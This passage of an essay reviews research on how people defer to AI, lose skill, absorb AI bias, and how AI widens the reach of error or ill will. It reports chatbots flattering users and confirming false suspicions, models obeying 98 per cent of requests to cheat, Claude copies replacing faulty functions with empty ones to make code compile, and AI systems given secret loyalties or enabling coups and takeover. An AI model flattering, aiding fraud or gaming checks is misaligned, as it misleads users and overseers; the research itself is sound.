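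Experience helped a lot, but the best readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. Readers in every group also departed from nearly one in five correct suggestions. They were not copying the machine blindly, but they too seldom disagreed with it when it was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and their error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product that a hospital would buy.

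Other medical studies have found similar results. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed autism correctly 62.5 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. They felt more confident when they used the AI, whether or not its suggestion was correct. The paper calls the rise in confidence significant, though its *p*-value of 0.058 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

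The Pakistani trial and the mammogram figures don't include an unaided score, so they can't show how much of the drop is harm from wrong advice and how much is the absence of help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided score. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline. According to the review, right advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to odds rather than probability, unless the professionals working alone were right less than one time in ten.

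### Cognitive surrender

The clearest comparison of right advice, wrong advice and no advice is in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School. They coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool while still thinking, as when someone uses a calculator to multiply but works out for herself what to multiply.

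Shaw and Nave ran three experiments using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a kettle and a cup cost £110 together, and the kettle costs £100 more than the cup. Most people first think the cup costs £10, but it costs £5. Participants answered seven such questions, and many could consult a chatbot beside the question. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

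The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0 per cent correctly when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong ones 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence in their own answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

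The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3 per cent of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. These participants had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

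In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the machine and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants. Money and feedback together roughly doubled the share of errors people caught, but people still missed most of them.

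Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, which probably overstates how often people surrendered. The planted answer was the intuitive one, and in the first experiment more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some of the people who accepted £10 for the cup would have written £10 anyway. The chatbot confirmed their mistake instead of causing it, much as the summary confirmed what the housing officer already thought about her tenants. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of how much harm access to the chatbot did.

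Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better when the AI was wrong, both in the first experiment and in the pooled results.

### When deferring is the right policy

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their data support this more strongly than the word "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still got roughly 51 per cent of the questions right, compared with 45.8 per cent for people without it.

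If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of questions, the average score with access to it is 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*). This exceeds 45.8, the average without access, when *q* is above about 0.36. We can do the same calculation for participants in the third experiment, with and without pay and feedback.

| Shaw and Nave's participants | Right without AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed for access to help |
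|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The chatbot had to be most accurate to help the people who tried hardest, because they would have answered more questions correctly without it. The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot equally often whatever its accuracy. This is doubtful, since people would presumably trust it more if it were nearly always right.

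When an AI system is highly accurate, deferring to it too little causes more errors than deferring too much. If the chatbot in the first experiment had been right on 95 per cent of questions, participants would have averaged about 69 per cent at the rates they showed. Copying its answer every time would have given them 95 per cent. The doctors who scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 would also have done better by copying its answers.

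This is a good argument for deferring to a system that has been accurate on similar cases. It is a weaker defence of the participants' deference, because they had no such record to go by. In the third experiment, they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. They deferred without knowing whether they should, and whether it helped them depended on the accuracy Shaw and Nave had chosen for the chatbot.

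### Rare and costly errors

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a council's inspectors, working alone, decide 10,000 cases a year and get 800 wrong, including two in which they pass a building that could kill people. Suppose the software would get only 300 wrong, but eight of those would be lethal. Deferring to the software would prevent 506 ordinary mistakes but add six lethal ones. If a lethal mistake does more than about 84 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the council should prefer its inspectors, even though they make far more mistakes.

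Vaccaro and colleagues likewise say that in reading scans and deciding bail, it may be worth keeping people involved even when AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very bad errors. They recommend that researchers weight mistakes by how serious they are. Many of the experiments they pooled measured performance only by overall accuracy.

The trials with planted errors are too small to show whether people catch the rare disastrous errors. Forty-four doctors with six cases each produce at most 264 diagnoses. An error that occurs in eight of every 10,000 cases would probably not appear in any of them.

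The planted errors were also frequent, affecting 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the cases that the second group of Pakistani doctors saw. Someone who sees a wrong recommendation once a year may check less carefully than someone who has just seen three. But a lethal mistake may be so glaring that even a tired inspector notices it. An organisation would have to test its own staff over months to find out which is true of them.

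### From the laboratory to the ward

Trained staff may catch more mistakes at work than the participants did in these experiments. The puzzle-solvers had no special knowledge, little or nothing to gain from a right answer, and only seven questions to learn how reliable the chatbot was. The doctors had more knowledge but could not examine a patient, order a test or ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, and few have tested advice given while a doctor is talking to the patient.

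Some evidence suggests that training protects people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiologists in training, the odds that an AI estimate would sway the more advanced trainees were about a tenth of the odds for the others. The study had only 20 participants, who read descriptions of breast scans rather than seeing the images, so the true effect could be much smaller. The result is consistent with the mammogram study, in which very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the right answer when the advice was wrong.

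Checking can also be harder at work than in a laboratory. People defer more when an answer is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A doctor on a ward may have to reread a long patient file to check one sentence of a summary while other patients wait, whereas a doctor in a trial has time set aside for six cases and knows that someone will mark her answers. The ward doctor may also have used the same software for a year and found it right nearly every time, an experience that a 75-minute trial cannot reproduce.

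### Loss of skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors as AI entered their daily work and examined whether those who had grown used to it did worse on days without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

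The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations. After AI had become routine, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall, so the true fall could be slight or very serious.

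Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the two had expected at most a small effect. The fall appeared in several centres and among most doctors. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes an accompanying comment that calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine.

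But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have had heavier workloads. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with about 31 per cent lower odds of detection, but the analysis could not adjust for everything that changed between the two periods. The study also included only 19 doctors and one AI system.

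Even if AI did cause the fall, patients may not be worse off overall, because a hospital that always has the AI switched on could find more adenomas than before. Its doctors' unaided skill would then matter mainly when the system broke down, when a doctor moved to a clinic without one, or when the AI missed a growth. In the last case the doctor is the only check left, and a doctor who relies on the marks on the screen may look less carefully where there are none. Budzyń and colleagues measured performance without AI, so their result does not show how often doctors catch what the AI has missed.

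The study also doesn't show why the doctors detected adenomas less often. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk suspected overreliance on AI was partly responsible. The doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have kept that ability but stopped searching as hard. A few weeks of regular practice without AI might restore the habit of searching, but a lost ability could take far longer to relearn. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire it.

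## Does AI strengthen people's own biases and bad intentions?

AI can strengthen a bias or dishonest aim that a person already has, though many of the measured effects are modest. In the trials with planted errors, people failed to catch mistakes that came from the machine. Mistakes can also start with a person, and an AI system may then learn them, agree with them or carry them out. AI can also correct people, and some of the experiments that showed harm showed this too.

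### A bias that comes back larger

Suppose a council trains its software on its officers' past decisions, and the officers have been slightly too hard on young tenants. The software may learn the bias and pass it on to new officers who never had it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether bias can spread this way, using pictures of faces.

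Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new sets. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, so a bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15.

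A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the program. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the program, they judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. When the program disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. They also learned the program's bias and applied it themselves. Among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the program's answer about the same faces, the share of "more sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last.

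Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the program. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53 per cent. Another 50 people saw these answers as they worked. When they disagreed with one, they changed their own answer only 11 per cent of the time, and their bias did not grow measurably.

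Part of the difference came from the program's stronger bias and part from people's respect for AI. By the last block, participants who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, as did those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. The figure was 61 per cent for people who knew they were working with a program.

The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were so inconsistent. The first group was right only 63 per cent of the time. When a program can't tell which answer is right, it scores best by guessing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the program on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", and it reproduced the same bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. A council should therefore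 worry most about software that has learned from erratic decisions, even if their average bias is small.

The experiment covers only one turn of the loop, since nobody trained a second program on the last group's answers. In that turn, a 3-point bias grew to 11 points. It could not keep growing at that rate for long, because the maximum is 50 points, the bias of a program that always gives the same answer. People also absorbed much less bias in another experiment, in which 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. One algorithm overstated the share by 25 points on average, but working with it shifted people's own estimates by only about 2 points. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

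Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial system that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. In the United States, only about 44 per cent of financial managers are men of any race. People who had seen these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

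### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint, which has the same title, describes a test with 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 per cent of them that they were not at fault.

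In the preprint's live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the chatbot either to take the person's side or not to. Afterwards, people who had talked to the chatbot instructed to take their side rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. But they rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

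These figures compare a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, so they can't show what people would have thought if they had talked to nobody. If the second chatbot challenged people, some of the difference may come from the benefit of criticism rather than the harm of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people more inclined to blame the other person in a conflict, or less able to see that person's side. The experiment did not measure willingness to apologise, so its results and the earlier figures could both be right.

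The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They were not measurably more certain of their views or less humble about them. These results suggest that if flattery does lasting damage, it may do so by making honest friends seem less rewarding.

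Warning people about flattery may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect on how right people felt.

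### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether flattery can mislead someone who weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose a woman who reasons this way wants to know whether a vaccine is safe and starts out undecided. In each round she says "safe" or "dangerous", with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two new facts and tells her one of them. The vaccine is safe, and each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to "safe" and otherwise points to "dangerous".

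An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, so it gives her misleading evidence 40 per cent of the time. A flattering chatbot picks the fact that best supports what she has just said. If she has said "dangerous", there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts points that way and the chatbot can support her truthfully.

Each fact that points to "dangerous" multiplies her odds for that view by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. As she leans further towards "dangerous", she says so more often, and the chatbot supports her more often.

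Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. When the chatbot flattered her in every round and could invent facts, she became that sure in half of the conversations. Even flattery in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not remove the effect.

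This user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and uses its answers to estimate how often it does. She did much better, but a moderately flattering chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Heavy flattery was easier for her to detect. The chatbot misled her more often when it selected true facts than when it made things up, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

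Probability theory limits how often this informed user can become confident of a falsehood. If she starts undecided and her beliefs about the chatbot are correct, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she thinks possible. The very high rates in the model therefore depend on misplaced trust. But even a low rate could affect many people, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million.

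*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also treats flattery as a biased choice of evidence. Suppose someone is trying to find a hidden rule for number sequences. The rule is "any rising numbers", but she guesses "rising even numbers". If a chatbot gives her the examples 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, she grows surer of her guess with each one, even though the chatbot has told her nothing false. A random example such as 3, 7, 10 would have shown her that the numbers don't have to be even.

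### What happens in real conversations

Wei Dai, who feared that AI might corrupt human values, asked for evidence of the size of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in about a week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, and a Claude model rated the conversations, so Anthropic was largely assessing its own product.

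They looked for conversations that might *disempower* users, meaning that the user could come away with false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her own values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) carried a severe risk of false beliefs, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

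In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude rarely invented facts. More often it agreed with what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer. Some users described ordinary events as signs that relatives or governments were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", which led them to further suspicions. In other conversations, users had Claude write messages to partners or relatives and sent them unchanged. Some later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

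In 0.048 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot. But the ratings are imprecise. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these users would have believed or done the same without Claude.

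Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but different people may also have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

### Handing a dishonest task to a machine

A person may also want to do something wrong and find it easier to ask a machine to do it than to do it herself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people reported ten rolls of a die and earned one cent per point reported. Reporting a two as a six earned them an extra four cents.

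When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a simple program report for them. When they told it exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, about half chose the honest set. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. In a second experiment people could choose whether to use the program, and those who did behaved in much the same way.

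The result for the dial needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of its seven settings as honest. People who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, and some participants may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid spelling out the lie, even to themselves.

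In one experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating, at similar rates for human and machine agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Many human agents instead reported the true die rolls, even though disobeying lost them money.

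Köbis and colleagues found a smaller gap in a second game, in which people earned money and declared it for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Machines carried out about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. People also asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked human agents to, 82.9 per cent against 85.0 per cent.

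Machines' greater obedience can lead to more cheating even if people's intentions stay the same. In the die game, 55 of the 390 participants, or about 14 in every 100, asked a machine to cheat as much as possible. At the rates above, human agents would carry out three to six of those 14 requests, and machines 13.

In the die game, a reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly refuse. The other three models mostly refused only when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions, and a developer can't write a ban for every kind of fraud. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

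### When AI corrects people

The ability to learn from an algorithm can make people more accurate as well as more biased. Glickman and Sharot also had participants make estimates about moving dots alongside an accurate algorithm. The average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. As with the faces, people gave their estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so they were not copying it. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the accurate algorithm kept improving.

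AI can also weaken beliefs that people hold firmly. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It follows up an earlier experiment in which people discussed such a theory with a chatbot. The first of its two studies (1,290 participants) tested which features of the original dialogue were necessary by removing them one at a time. The second (903 participants) compared the full dialogue to a single message and to a chat about an unrelated topic.

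The comparison with the unrelated chat is important because the studies admitted only people whose belief was in the upper half of the scale. Some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway, as unusually high scores on any noisy test tend to fall on a retest. In the first study, the spread of ratings among people who had the full dialogue grew from 15.6 to 24.6 points. We would expect this if some people changed their minds a great deal and others hardly at all, so many people's beliefs may have barely changed despite the average fall.

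### What decides the direction

Much depends on how developers train a system. They commonly train models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment got better ratings than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs also gave better ratings than average, while users who had acted against their own values gave much worse ones. A developer who relied on such ratings would learn about harms that users notice, but might reward the model for harms that users overlook.

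Training on human preferences does not necessarily increase the problem, though. Sharma and colleagues tested a program developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. They gave it 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had it choose among several responses to each. The responses it chose were about as likely to be disempowering as the full set, so it did little to encourage or remove such answers.

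What users ask for also matters. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Letting users choose their chatbot's manner would help people who want to hear that they are wrong, but many others would probably use the setting to get more agreement. The way a system takes instructions can also restrain its users. In the die game, people asked for less cheating when they had to spell out every report than when they could set a general goal.

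A third person who sees an exchange between a user and an AI may interrupt it. None of these experiments directly varied whether anyone else was watching, so the evidence is indirect. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model hears only from the chatbot. Friends can contradict a user whom a chatbot has flattered, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, but only if she tells them about the conversation. In the die game, the rolls appeared on a screen instead of being made in private, which Köbis and colleagues note tends to make people more honest. A dishonest manager who gives orders to an employee also creates a witness who may refuse. Software is less likely to refuse, but it may keep a better record of what the manager asked for. An auditor who reads that record could catch fraud that an employee would have kept quiet about.

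## How far can one person's error or ill will reach with AI?

The cheats in the die game could gain only a few cents. Outside the laboratory, the harm a careless or malicious person can do depends on their leverage, which AI can increase in four ways. It can supply skill they lack, do more work than they could alone, do it faster, and let them act without needing other people's consent.

Suppose a council leader wants to drive the tenants out of an estate so that he can sell the land to a friend. Without AI, he needs a lawyer to find grounds for eviction, clerks to write 3,000 letters, and several weeks in which everyone involved keeps quiet. An AI system might find the grounds and fit each letter to one family's circumstances by evening, before a newspaper or an opposition councillor hears of the plan. It might also do this without any lawyers or clerks, who could have refused to help.

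The effects of the four routes multiply. Let *W* be the number of people who want to do a particular harm, *s* the share with the skill to try, *k* the number of attempts each of them makes, and *b* the chance that an attempt gets past everyone who might stop it. The expected number of successes is *W*·*s*·*k*·*b*. If 1,000 people want to do the harm, 1 per cent have the skill, each of those tries once and 10 per cent of attempts get through, one attempt succeeds on average. If AI doubles *s*, *k* and *b*, the average rises to eight. Greater speed can raise both *k* and *b*, because it leaves time for more attempts and gives other people less time to react.

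Defenders can use AI too. If AI doubles only the share of people with the skill and the number of attempts each makes, defenders can keep the number of successes at one by stopping 97.5 per cent of attempts instead of 90. The formula also applies to well-meaning people if *W* counts those who hold a mistaken belief and would act on it.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

A harmless case suggests how large the gain can be. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a tool developers use to run and package JavaScript code, from 535,496 lines of a language called Zig into Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner directed up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and they finished in 11 days at a cost of about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate,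 11 days of one person's time replaced three years of work, roughly a hundredfold gain.

The estimate is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool that it runs on the new version, as Sumner had said. This finding confirms that the new version is in use, but not Sumner's estimate of how long people would have taken to write it.

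Sumner spent most of the 11 days looking for mistakes in the process. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the changes, were told to look for faults. Early on, some copies overwrote one another's work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He changed the instructions after each problem. At the end he relied on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million automatic checks.

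Even so, 19 known faults got past the reviewers, the tests and Sumner, and the team has since fixed them. One came from a temporary value that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, so he already had the basic skill, and the port gained most from the extra work and speed that AI provided. He also needed less agreement from other people. A year-long rewrite would have meant halting other improvements, and he says the team would never have done it. Instead he tried it as a week's experiment, changed his mind when the tests began to pass, and merged the result. He seems to have judged well, but the same method could have carried a bad decision just as far. The council leader's evictions, unlike the port, would not have a million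 automatic checks that could stop them.

### When a few people are enough

Most people with a hundred times more reach would do no great harm, but with some technologies a handful of exceptions could be enough to cause it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

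In Bostrom's main example, the physicist Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, as he did in reality. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have tried to keep this secret, but he would have had to explain why other physicists should stop publishing, and that would have spread the secret. If a government closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would try to work out the reason. Bostrom expects that once the method was known, nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see the result would destroy many cities.

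Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

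Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. The image of the urn may mislead, because the danger of one invention depends on what else people have invented. A new pathogen is less dangerous in a world that can make a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a vulnerability can close again once protection becomes affordable. AI could bring about such a vulnerability sooner by lowering the skill that a destructive technology requires, or help to close it by speeding up work on protection.

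He argues that general protection against easy mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Such surveillance would guard against the worst private citizens by giving enormous power to rulers, whom Russell considered the main danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

One person's mistake can also be enough to cause harm when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups of well-meaning people, any one of whom can act for the whole group. Each person estimates how much good the act would do, and some estimates are too high. If everyone follows their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

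Suppose 11 laboratories independently discover a method that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial. If each acts on its own judgement, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one publishes. If they voted and accepted the majority's decision, the chance of publication would be about 3 in 10,000. The vote lowers the risk without improving any laboratory's judgement, because it stops a mistaken minority from publishing.

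Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore argue that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, for example by deferring to the group. But giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If the method were beneficial and each laboratory had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one would block it would be 69 per cent. A lone scientist who defers to the group can also end up keeping quiet about a danger that her colleagues have missed.

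AI makes the curse worse if it increases the number of people who can act alone. It can also lead people who rely on the same system to make the same mistake. This can reduce the risk when each of them can act alone, but increase it when they decide by majority vote. Suppose all 11 laboratories follow the answer of one AI system which, like each laboratory, has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that any of them publishes falls from 69 to 10 per cent, but the chance that the majority votes to publish rises from 3 in 10,000 to 10 per cent.

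### Many hands

Large undertakings have usually needed many people to cooperate, some of whom could refuse. This *many-hands* check has sometimes stopped a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, and any refusal stops it. The chance that all of them take part is only 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all take part is 60 per cent. If AI does everything, nobody is left to refuse. So AI could make refusal a weaker check on such plots long before it could replace every soldier and official.

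This calculation probably overstates the check, because leaders can replace people who refuse and can often do without them. People also watch what others do, so they tend to obey or refuse together. Leaders found enough people willing to carry out many of the worst crimes of the twentieth century. But machines may still be much more obedient than people, as they were in the die game.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. Someone with access to AI development could give AI systems secret loyalties that would be hard to detect and could pass to later systems. A few people could keep for themselves AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons development. The first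 two dangers mainly reduce the number of people whose consent the plotters need, while the third gives the plotters more skill and speed.

The report's scenarios are possible futures, so we can't use them to judge how likely such a coup is. Physically controlling a country would require either machines that can do much of what soldiers do or enough people who still obey. Opponents might have good AI of their own, and citizens could strike or refuse to pay taxes. This resistance would weaken if AI did most of the work that citizens now do, because strikes have little effect when the strikers' work isn't needed.

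Leaders might also remove the many-hands check without planning a coup. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that when AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies will come under pressure to use it widely and cut back on the people who verify its decisions, because they might otherwise lose to rivals who do. A government could replace its clerks with AI to save money, leaving nobody to object if a later government gives an unlawful order.

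In a coup of this kind, AI failures could also add to the harm the plotters intend. The plotters would have to give AI systems a great deal of power and could not easily have people check them, because those people might expose the plot. If the systems had acquired goals of their own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacle to an AI takeover. If the systems misjudged the situation, perhaps by mistaking a protest for an armed attack, no officer would be there to question the response.

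### Obedient AI and bad masters

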